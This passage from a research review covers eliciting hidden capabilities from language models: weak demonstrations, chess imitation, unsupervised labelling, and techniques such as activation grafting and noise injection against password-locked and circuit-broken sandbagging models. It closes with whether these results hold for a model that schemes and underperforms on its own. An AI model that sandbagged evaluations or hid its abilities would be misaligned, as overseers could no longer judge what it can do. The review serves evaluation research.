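| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |

Training on ordinary wrong answers helped the student, but training on completely flawed reasoning made it worse. A solution's final answer doesn't reliably show how flawed its reasoning is. When Chandra and colleagues read ten of the 27B model's solutions with wrong answers, six had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed.

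Training on wrong answers also hurt performance on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to hit a target. Three students scored 34% to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the precise sequence of operations the puzzle requires. A demonstrator who plans well but makes mistakes carrying out the plan can therefore be useful, while one who misunderstands the subject may do harm. An evaluator without an answer key may struggle to tell them apart.

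Chandra and colleagues also propose that wrong solutions can help because a student learns more easily from text written by a similar model. On MATH, training on correct solutions written by people brought the 2B student to 17%, less than training on the 27B model's wrong solutions did. Having the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions raised the 2B student from 17% to 20% and a 9B student from 30% to 37%. But similarity can't be the whole explanation. At the start of training, the completely flawed solutions were about as predictable to the student as the correct ones (a loss of 0.59 against 0.57), yet the student scored 15 points lower after training on them.

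Every student and demonstrator in Yuan and colleagues' experiment was a Qwen2.5 model, and this similarity may have helped. Yu and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on solutions from a 12B Gemma model. The student scored 38.5% when trained on correct solutions and 38.4% when trained on wrong ones. Both scores were a few points lower than with a Qwen demonstrator but about twice the student's starting score.

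### Memorised test questions

Most of these students are Qwen models, and most of the benchmarks are old and public. If the test questions and their answers were in a model's pretraining data, training on almost any long solutions might help the model recall them.

There is evidence of this problem in RL. Qwen models improved on MATH even when trained with spurious rewards, which have nothing to do with whether an answer is right. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to the models having memorised benchmark problems, and reports that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on a clean benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or OLMo models.

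Yuan and colleagues' 7B student is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and their main results are on the same 500 MATH problems. Some of the student's rise from 60.2% to 71.2% could therefore be recall. The two contamination studies don't show how much, because they tested RL with meaningless rewards rather than SFT on weak solutions.

Yu and colleagues' results on AIME 2026 are a better check for memorisation, because all four student models predate that competition. Their average score rose from 1.3% to 5.5% with correct solutions and to 5.6% with wrong ones. On AIME 2024, which the models might have seen, the average rose from 2.9% to 8.0% with either set. The gain was almost as large on the 2026 exam (about four points) as on the 2024 exam (about five), which suggests that memorisation explains little of the improvement. But these are small gains on 30-question exams, and they don't rule out memorisation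 as a cause of the much larger gains on MATH.

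## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

The students trained on written reasoning had learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models only on records of chess games. Chess ratings also measure strength independently of imitation, because they depend on winning rather than on playing like anyone in particular. Two of the three models became stronger than every player in their training data.

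### Training on weak players' games

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website where the average player has a rating of around 1500. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games from 2023 and made three training sets, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a 50-million-parameter model on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training text didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings, so the models had to infer where the pieces stood from the moves alone.

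To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. They had already estimated Stockfish's ratings at those levels (1552, 1842 and 2142) from several hundred games against other programs on Lichess. A model lost if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

They repeated the test at *temperatures* from 0.001 to 1.5. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most likely moves. If a model gives a move probability p, its chance of playing that move at temperature τ is proportional to p^(1/τ). Suppose it gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, it plays them in those proportions. At 0.5, the proportions become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0.001 it plays the first move almost every time. The models outplayed the players in their training data only at low temperatures.

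| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 | Stronger than every player it learned from? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | Similar to its players | No |

Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% against the weaker player, counting draws as half. The advantage at the lowest rating cap is therefore far too large to be noise. The 1300 model's 200-point advantage is less certain because it depends on Stockfish's estimated ratings, which are uncertain by 45 points or more. The models' ratings also come from games against a program rather than against people, as the human players' ratings do.

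### Why the most common move is often better

Zhang and colleagues use *transcendence* for a model's outperforming the best of its demonstrators, the stricter of the two conditions based on average scores. They prove that perfect imitation can't achieve this at a temperature of 1 if every demonstrator contributes equally in every position. Such a model plays as if it picked one of the players at random before each move. With k players f₁ to fₖ, its average score is

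R(h) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

because an average can't exceed its largest member. At a low temperature, the model instead plays whichever move is most common among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence is then possible if and only if

R(h_max) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

where h_max is a model that always plays the most common move. In other words, the players' most popular choices have to be better, on average, than the choices of their best individual player.

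Majority voting illustrates how a model can outplay the players it learned from. Suppose three players each find the right move 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and there is only one tempting wrong move. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if the three players always make the same mistakes in the same positions, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single player.

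A chess position offers many wrong moves, so the right move can be the most common choice even if players find it less than half the time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two players who usually choose badly, but in different ways. Suppose both find the right move 40% of the time, but otherwise one plays a bad rook move and the other a bad queen move. A model trained equally on both gives the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%, so at a low temperature it almost always plays the right move. Neither player would improve by playing their own most frequent move more often, because that move is a mistake.

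The Maia project had already noticed the effect in its chess programs, each of which imitates people at one level of skill. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that playing against the version trained on 1100-rated players is like playing a committee of them. That version reaches about 1500 on Lichess, which prompted Zhang and colleagues' research. But the model still makes many of the players' mistakes. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Mistakes that predictable are shared across players, and where one is the most common move, a low temperature makes the model play it every time.

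### Avoiding a few costly mistakes

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues studied 100 games that the 1000 model played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest level of Stockfish. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate how each would affect the chance of winning. The low temperature raised the estimated chance by only about two percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move more often, 30% of the time instead of 23%.

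The gains were concentrated in a fairly small number of positions, where the chance of winning sometimes rose by more than five points. We should expect this if the model mainly avoids occasional blunders. A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and still lose it with one bad move that other weak players would often have avoided.

Lower temperatures also suppress the model's own errors, such as illegal moves, so voting among the players doesn't account for all of the difference between temperatures. But a model that imitated its players perfectly at a temperature of 1 would only match their average, so correcting imitation errors can't fully explain why the 1000 model outplays the best of them.

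The theory makes an important simplification by assuming that every player has a known way of choosing a move in every position. After about 15 moves, most positions in a chess game have never occurred before, so there are no votes to count. The model has to estimate what players like these would do, based on positions it has seen. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' internal activity reflected features such as which side was winning, and they take this as a sign that the models can generalise to new positions in this way.

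### Why the advantage disappeared

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model gained nothing because the players it learned from were too similar. In their account, a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes.

They tested this by measuring how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. The measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players spread evenly across all legal moves. Variety was highest in the 1000 set and lowest in the 1500 set, as they predicted. However, stronger players may agree more because they agree on good moves, so the measure does not show how often they share mistakes. It also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

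The models' design may also have limited how well they played. The 1000 and 1300 models both finished at about 1500, and the 1500 model did not get past that level either, so it could be roughly the limit for a small model that can't see the board. At a temperature of 0.001, a model given five attempts at a legal move would almost always repeat its first one, so a model that lost track of a piece would usually forfeit the game.

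Evidence from Maia suggests that the small model is not the whole explanation. Maia works from the position on the board, yet *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that strength increases much less from one version to the next than it does among the players they imitate. It also finds that the strongest version, which imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, appears clearly weaker than they are, except in bullet chess, where players have very little time. This conflicts with an earlier claim by Anderson and colleagues that every version plays above its training level.

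The exception for bullet chess suggests that the models fall short because they don't plan. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, while Maia chooses a move without searching possible continuations. In a very fast game, people also have to rely on intuition. The 2021 paper also found that adding a search through possible moves reduced the models' shortfall. A vote can remove a strong player's slips, but it can't replace calculation that the model is unable to do. When the demonstrators are good, this inability may be a bigger problem than a lack of variety, although the paper did not test Zhang and colleagues' models.

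### Learning each subject from the right person

Demonstrators often know different things. Zhang and colleagues also analyse players who always find the right move in one kind of position and guess at random in all others. Suppose there are ten such players, each with a different speciality, and 30 legal moves in every position. The nine guessers spread their choices evenly, so each wrong move gets 3% of the total. The right move gets 13%, because the specialist always plays it. A model that plays the most common move is always right, even though each player finds the right move only 13% of the time overall.

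This depends heavily on the other nine guessing at random. If just two of them always fall for the same trap, that mistake makes up about 22% of the choices and the right move about 12%, so the model makes the mistake every time. Shared misconceptions like this are common in real life.

Abreu and colleagues show that a model can overcome shared misconceptions if people mostly write about what they know. For two demonstrators a and b, the model can beat both at a temperature of 1 only if

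average of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0

over the test questions. Here r(a) is how well a does on a question, and g(a) is the share of the training answers to that question that come from a. Whoever does better on a question must tend to supply more of the answers.

Suppose the lawyer and the cryptographer from the earlier example each supply 90% of the answers in their own subject. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 then scores 90% on the exam, compared with 50% for each of them. Lowering the temperature raises its score to 100%. If each person instead supplies half the answers in each subject, the model scores 50%, and lowering the temperature does not help.

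Abreu and colleagues divided about 54,500 fictional facts into 5,000 areas and simulated experts who each knew either 1% or 10% of the facts. They also varied how closely the experts kept to the areas they knew. With enough experts, the trained model answered almost every question correctly, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own areas. An evaluator with several partial demonstrators should therefore ask each only for the parts they can do well. Asking everyone to attempt everything produces more demonstrations, but the additional ones could outweigh the specialists' demonstrations.

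An evaluator who doesn't know which demonstrators are good at what may be able to estimate this from the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) tested such a method on endgames from Lichess. The method lost an average of 3.27 pawns' worth per move, compared with 4.00 for plain imitation and 12.30 for random moves. Both trained models still played badly. The averages depend mostly on rare, very large losses, because the test counted a position with unavoidable checkmate as a loss of 100 pawns.

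### Combining facts that nobody holds together

A specialist could have answered each of those questions. Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that none of the simulated experts could answer, because each required two facts known to different experts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on paragraphs of single facts from all the experts and on 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. The examples taught the model what a two-step question looks like without revealing any of the test answers.

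The model answered 34% of the new two-step questions correctly, while a simple guessing rule got 20%. It knew nearly all the single facts, so its failures came from combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, and varying the wording of the single facts raised it to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into an easier kind of problem, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

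They explain the ability to combine facts by assuming that training favours simple solutions. A model can either memorise every two-step answer or store the single facts and learn to chain them. Chaining should be simpler once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed allowance for learning to chain. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, this condition may well have held, but the model still got two-thirds of the new questions wrong. A language model can evidently have all the necessary facts without reliably combining them internally.

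These results concern models that combine knowledge their demonstrators already had. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover skill discovery, where a model would learn a skill that no demonstrator has.

### What a vote cannot supply

Zhang and colleagues write that their chess results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. If nobody in the training data would play a particular sacrifice, a model that matches their choices gives it a probability of zero, and no temperature can change that. The model may play a better game than any of its players could, but it does so by combining moves that they often find.

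A model needs another source of information, such as search or reward, to find moves outside the players' repertoire. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses RL to improve a chess network beyond what it learned by imitation. That network had learned from a program that searches ahead, so its demonstrator was far stronger than the players in Zhang and colleagues' data.

It is less clear how well the voting effect carries over to written answers. Zhang and colleagues tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved their scores. They had no scores for the people who wrote the training text, so the result does not show that the models outperformed them. The answers were also short, and people rarely write the same long solution. A model that chooses one token at a time may therefore begin a long solution the way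 most people would but end up with one that few people would have written. Tom Cunningham's essay *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists noise first among five mechanisms that could let an imitator outperform people, so voting may not be the only mechanism that matters in language.

### Telling a vote from a hidden ability

The chess models learned all their chess from the games they were trained on. Burns and colleagues' student models, by contrast, had already seen chess games in pretraining, and a locked model has already been trained to do the task when given its password. The chess models therefore needed an enormous number of games, while one good demonstration can be enough for a locked model.

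When a model trained on thousands of answers from many people outperforms all of them, it may have learned to give their most common answers, or it may have used prior knowledge. For questions with short answers, an evaluator can score the most common answer to each question as if it came from another demonstrator. If the model scores no higher, giving the most common answers is enough to explain its score. If it scores much higher, it may have used prior knowledge, although it could also have learned from specialists whom the others outvoted.

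A more direct comparison is to train a second model, known to lack the skill, on the same demonstrations. If it improves just as much, the demonstrations probably taught the skill. If only the first model improves, that model is more likely to have had the skill already, as long as the two models learn new material about equally well.

Voting probably helps little when all the demonstrations come from one model, as with Llama-7B's answers to the locked models' problems, because additional answers mostly repeat that model's systematic mistakes. An evaluator who can't find a better demonstrator may gain more by finding several equally weak ones with different backgrounds.

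## Elicitation without a demonstrator

Sometimes an evaluator has no useful demonstrator, either because nobody can attempt the task or because the attempts are so poor that imitating them would make the model worse. The evaluator can then have the model label the training examples itself, or change the model's internal activity while it answers. Neither approach supplies worked answers, so an improvement is good evidence that the model already had the ability. Both also help explain why a few demonstrations can be enough to elicit abilities a model already has.

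### Labels that predict one another

A pretrained model that has read a lot of mathematics may be able to tell right solutions from wrong ones, even if it does badly when asked directly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed internal coherence maximization (ICM) to elicit such knowledge without using any correct answers. They reasoned that labels based on a concept the model knows, such as correctness, make each other easier to predict, while arbitrary labels don't.

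ICM gives a labelled dataset D the score

U(D) = α × [sum over all examples of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)] − contradictions.

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and P is the probability the pretrained model gives that label when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. The weight α is usually 50. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as true.

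Suppose the dataset has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The rule against contradictions leaves four ways to label them. The labels that favour both honesty and correct code score highest, because each preference makes the other easy to predict. Favouring both lying and cheating is also a regular pattern, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

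ICM builds its set of labels gradually because there are far too many possible sets to check them all. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and recalculates U. The new label stays if U has risen, and may stay even if U has fallen, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The search can also return to earlier examples and correct their labels.

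The separate repair step matters because contradictions have little effect on U. With α at 50, raising the probability of one label from 90% to 95% adds 2.7 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2 (the formula counts it once in each direction).

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models that learned from ICM's labels, from human or correct labels, and from labels by GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model.

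| Task | ICM's labels | Human or correct labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% |

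On the last task, the model did much better than people, who scored about 60%. On Alpaca, ICM's labels beat human labels, but each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and found that models learned more from ICM's. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a weak supervisor's errors did more harm than random ones. This may be because a weak supervisor's errors are new to the student, while ICM's errors are mostly ones the model would have made anyway.

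ICM can't elicit a concept that the model doesn't connect with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model certainly had the concept of the sun, but nothing in the task marked it as relevant, and ICM did no better than guessing. A few correctly labelled pairs could have shown that the label depended on mentioning the sun. Demonstrations can therefore specify which of the model's concepts the evaluator wants, and ICM has no access to that information.

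### How much does the search add?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. An evaluator without correct labels couldn't measure this accuracy, so they wouldn't know when to stop the search.

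They then tried simpler methods on the same datasets. The simplest was to put a few examples in the prompt with random labels, half "true" and half "false". These labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the method still closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the model's score with no examples and its score with many correctly labeled ones.

A slightly better method has the model label some examples, removes contradictions, and puts the labeled examples in the prompt for the next round. This closed 83% to 100% of the same gap. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models on labels made this way, they closed 91% to 99% of the gap between untrained models and models fine-tuned on correct labels.

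The result with random labels is strong evidence that examples can work by showing the model what the task is. But the models weren't hiding anything. They also had to answer with a single word, so some of the gain came from learning the format. Part of the original gap was due to Wen and colleagues' prompts, which ended with a stray space that leads Llama models to predict a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model wrote a distance from Spain instead of "Paris".

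Two of the other comparisons look weaker. In the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with no examples and about 78% with many correct ones. The model did outperform people, but it needed little elicitation to do so. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the answer key, because it required two answers to a question to get the same label exactly when their correct labels matched. A model that identified one false answer could therefore get several others right even if it could not judge them separately.

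The close match with correct labels also depended on small training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while most of the self-labelling methods gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues think the models learned something new from the larger sets of correct labels. If so, training on self-made labels could help an evaluator separate the abilities a model already had from those it gained from correct labels.

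### When something is more salient than the truth

*Salience* matters even when the model has learned the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and similar methods as searches for the set of answers that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model. On this account, these methods could select a widespread misconception if the model assigns it a higher probability than the truth.

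*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on datasets designed to cause this kind of failure. It replaces ICM with repeated self-labelling, which takes less compute, and also tests *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

In one test, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less important to the model. Given prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

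Another test used sequences of computer commands, a few of which were malicious. Evaluators face a similar situation, since the behaviour they are looking for is often rare. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, no method that used them ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one more than 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger did so 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Correct examples from an easy, unrelated task can be more useful than a large set of unlabelled examples from the target task.

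A locked model would probably be harder still. It has learned to give weak answers that follow a regular pattern, so a search for labels that predict one another could easily settle on them. Prompts with up to ten correct examples did not unlock Greenblatt and colleagues' models, and random labels are unlikely to do better. Canavan and colleagues exclude models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, and warn that failures can go unnoticed when nobody has correct labels.

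### Setting one coordinate to its honest value

A locked model produces both its weak and strong answers with the same weights, so something in its internal activity must determine which it gives. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) presents a way to change that activity directly.

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. We can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Le and colleagues recorded activations with and without the password, using about 40 pairs. At each layer, they found the direction v, of length 1, that leads from the average sandbagging point to the average honest point. A point's position along this direction is its coordinate, h·v. Reference-grafting replaces the coordinate with t, its average value in the honest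 runs:

h → h − (h·v)v + tv.

In two dimensions, if v points along the horizontal axis and t is 10, the point (3, 4) moves to (10, 4), with its vertical position unchanged. The value of t is the same for every question, so it can't reveal any answers.

The researchers grafted at only five layers, which they chose one at a time by adding whichever layer brought the model's answer probabilities closest to those in the honest runs. On a locked Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the chosen layers recovered the whole gap, five random layers recovered 74%, and grafting at every candidate layer recovered only 45%.

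Le and colleagues tested eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked score and the score with the password, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Pushing the activations in a random direction recovered almost none of it.

They also moved the coordinate gradually in the smallest model, where it was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way, near +31, and then levelled off. Setting the coordinate to 0 moves it only 29% of the way, which explains why doing so recovered just a third of the gap. In other models, 0 was closer to the honest value and worked much better.

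Le and colleagues describe this as a gate with a threshold. Most of the rise happened over about a third of the distance, so the gate isn't perfectly sharp. The test may make it look sharper than it is. A multiple-choice answer changes only when one letter becomes more probable than another, so a gradual change inside the model can produce a sudden change in its score.

These locks also differed from those that imitate a weaker model. The gap was at least 77 percentage points in all eleven models, so every locked model scored at most 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In the 32-billion-parameter model the gap was 98 points, so when locked it almost always chose a wrong answer. A model has to recognise the right answer to avoid it so reliably. Grafting may therefore have been easier here than it would be with a model that doesn't work out the right answer while locked.

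The programming results are a better comparison because the locked models there did imitate a weaker model. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models specialised in code. In a general model, it recovered only 39% and lowered that model's score with the password by 22 points.

### Why a switch would explain unlocking by a few examples

If one coordinate largely determines which policy a locked model follows, fine-tuning only has to move that coordinate past the threshold. Every correct demonstration would push it in the same direction, whatever its subject, so a few could be enough. This would also explain why good demonstrations from one part of a task, such as algebra, mostly unlocked the other parts in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments.

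A weak demonstrator's correct answers would push the coordinate toward the strong policy, but many of its wrong answers would push it toward the weak policy, so the coordinate might never cross the threshold, even with thousands of examples.

This explanation is an inference, since Le and colleagues show that grafting and fine-tuning reach about the same score, which doesn't prove that they work the same way. Recording the coordinate during fine-tuning would be a more direct test. A single switch also can't explain everything about weak demonstrations, since the models trained on Llama-7B's answers often ended up between their weak and strong levels.

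### The method still needs an honest reference

Grafting doesn't require worked answers, but someone has to get the model to answer honestly at least a few times. In most of these experiments, the researchers did this with the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. A few honest examples could replace it. In tests on two models, two pairs of honest and sandbagging runs gave a direction that recovered 97% of the gap, and five pairs recovered all of it. Without the password, a version of the method recovered only about 28%.

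An evaluator could take the honest examples from a harmless subject and apply the resulting direction to a dangerous one. A direction found on school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

However, the direction depends on what caused the sandbagging. When Le and colleagues told a model to answer badly and used the resulting direction on a model with a trained lock, they recovered about 0%. An evaluator therefore can't undo a lock of unknown origin with a direction found by prompting a model to sandbag.

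Models trained by RL to underperform on tests had yet another direction. Grafting with it recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when the model answered with a single letter. When RL had trained the model to underperform in longer answers, grafting failed to recover fluent, correct answers in three of four runs.

### Circuit-broken models

Further training can also make a lock resist this kind of editing. In a *circuit-broken* model, this training has changed the internal activity without the password so that it no longer resembles the activity with it. Le and colleagues applied this to a locked model on which grafting had recovered 99% of the gap. Afterwards, grafting made the score slightly worse (a recovery of −11%), and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

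The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of its original level when given the password, and removing the extra training restored the ordinary lock. Le and colleagues also tried a more complex edit that nearly reproduced the unlocked activations, but it recovered none of the ability. They infer that later layers disrupt the activity again each time the model runs, which undoes any fixed edit made at an earlier layer. A single switch therefore doesn't explain every lock.

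Scores can be misleading here too. On a circuit-broken model released by another research group, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When they had the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and grafting actually recovered only 35%. Evaluators should read an edited model's text as well as compare answer-letter probabilities.

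Fine-tuning may do better on circuit-broken models than the 19% suggests. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two circuit-broken Mistral models on correct demonstrations. Depending on the type of fine-tuning, one reached 55% to 58% accuracy and the other 29% to 34%. The two studies used different models and training set-ups, so circuit-breaking alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning will work.

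### Switching off parts of the model and adding noise

Niyigaba and colleagues' main method targets *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They prompted the model either to answer honestly or to underperform, and measured how closely the outputs of different heads varied together in each case. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections to others in their group.

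With a Mistral model told to underperform, this raised MMLU accuracy from about 24% to 53%, whereas switching off random heads left accuracy at 22%. Across four models, the method lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points, so it did little general damage.

The method was much less useful on trained locks. Since an evaluator wouldn't have the password, Niyigaba and colleagues got a rough honest reference by starting the model's answer with a phrase that committed it to answering correctly. That phrase alone brought two locked models to 57% and 50%. Also switching off the selected heads added about half a point in one case and nothing in the other. Head ablation therefore has a similar limitation to grafting, because it needs a contrast between honest answers and sandbagging, and one that works for prompted sandbagging may not work for a trained lock.

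Noise injection doesn't need a reference for honest performance. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) added small random numbers to all of a model's weights. This should normally make a model worse, but it might disrupt sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability. The team tried 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers and kept the best score.

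This raised the scores of all five models told to underperform, on all three multiple-choice tests, with gains ranging from 18% to more than tenfold. Models told to do their best improved by at most about 7%, and some of that gain probably came from picking the best of many attempts. Tice and colleagues also tested one locked model, whose score rose to 2.7 times its original level.

Later results for locked models are much worse. Noise recovered 0% to 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' eleven models. Niyigaba and colleagues got about 16% accuracy on two locked models, below the 25% expected from guessing, and almost 0% on two circuit-broken ones. Their results varied widely from one run to the next, even with models told to underperform. They chose the amount of noise using separate questions, whereas Tice and colleagues reported the best score on the test itself. This may explain part of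 the difference.

Adding noise still takes little effort if an evaluator has access to the weights. A large jump in the score would be a good reason to investigate further, but because the method has failed on locked models, an evaluator can't treat the absence of a jump as evidence that a model has no hidden capabilities.

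## Whether the results hold for a model that hides ability by itself

In the experiments on hidden ability, the researchers always caused the underperformance themselves. Niyigaba and colleagues describe two established ways to do this: training a lock into the model, or telling it in the prompt to do badly. Evaluators worry more about a model that underperforms for its own reasons, perhaps because it is *scheming* (pretending to share its developers' goals while pursuing others). They can't build such a model on demand, so they have to judge how closely the models they can build resemble it.

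Roger and Greenblatt (2024), in *[Paper] Stress-testing capability elicitation by training password-locked models*, call their results a "moderate update" against the idea that a scheming model could sandbag effectively on similar tasks if evaluators take countermeasures. They think people who were more pessimistic than they were at the start should update more. But password-locked models differ from scheming models in several ways that could make their hidden ability easier to elicit.

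### Rehearsed answers

The locked models had practised giving strong answers. A scheming model may never have had that practice, and would have to work out good answers from more general knowledge. If its training data had contained plenty of good answers, evaluators could use those as demonstrations. The practice may make the ability more salient in locked models than in a model that hides ability by itself. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model without its password could be very unlikely to give a strong answer and still be more likely to give one than a model with a naturally hidden ability.

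Roger and Greenblatt reply that good answers are probably salient to a scheming model too. One plausible reason is that a model underperforming on purpose has to keep track of what a good answer looks like to avoid giving one. They add that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, so a future scheming model might be easier to unlock than a locked model with 7 billion parameters.

This reply doesn't cover a model that never learned to use its knowledge, because such a model has no reason to keep track of good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that SFT may need many more demonstrations in this case, and that their results are less informative about unintentional failures than about deliberate sandbagging.

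The objection makes the discouraging result for weak demonstrations look worse. The locked models outperformed Llama-7B after training, probably in part because training could draw on strong answers they had rehearsed. A model without that rehearsal might gain even less from the same demonstrations.

### Locks added late in training

The locks in the main experiments came from fine-tuning models that had already learned the task. Earlier work found that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes to a model, which more fine-tuning easily reverses. Underperformance that developed throughout pretraining might be much harder to remove. Le and colleagues could undo many trained locks by editing one direction in a model's activity, which suggests that those locks were simple. They limit this conclusion to the models they studied.

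Greenblatt and colleagues tested the objection on an artificial task small enough to train models on from scratch. Each of the task's 32 functions turns a row of four digits into another row of four digits. The model receives the names of some functions and a starting row, and has to apply the functions in order. In one example, it receives functions 3 and 5 and the digits 1 6 1 8. Function 3 turns these into 0 9 0 7, function 5 turns that into 0 0 7 9, and the model has to write both rows.

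The strong policy gets all 32 functions right. The weak policy treats 16 of them as if they left the digits unchanged, so it would solve about a quarter of the problems that use two functions picked at random.

The researchers then trained small models with 18 million parameters. They taught some to do the task correctly first and then locked them by fine-tuning, as in the main experiments. From the first training step, they trained others on the mixture of strong and weak answers, so these models never went through an unlocked stage.

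Models locked from scratch needed two to four times as much data as models locked by fine-tuning to unlock to the same extent. They did eventually unlock, and the number of demonstrations was small overall. Among the fine-tuned models, those locked with more data were harder to unlock.

The objection is right that the way a lock forms affects how hard it is to undo, but the increase in demonstrations needed here was modest. If the same factor applied to the main experiments, an evaluator who needed four good demonstrations would need at most 16. We can't assume it does, because pretraining a language model involves vastly more data and a much wider range of behaviour than this task. The comparison also doesn't show how many more demonstrations an evaluator would need if they were weak. A lock can be hard to undo even if it didn't form during pretraining, as the circuit-broken models show.

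On the artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues also looked for weak sample unlocking, the small rise in accuracy that some locked models showed after training on the weak policy's own answers. They saw at most a slight sign of it in one of the models locked by fine-tuning, and none in the models locked from scratch. They call these results preliminary, but they support the suspicion that the effect is an artifact of locking by fine-tuning.

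### A model that influences what it learns

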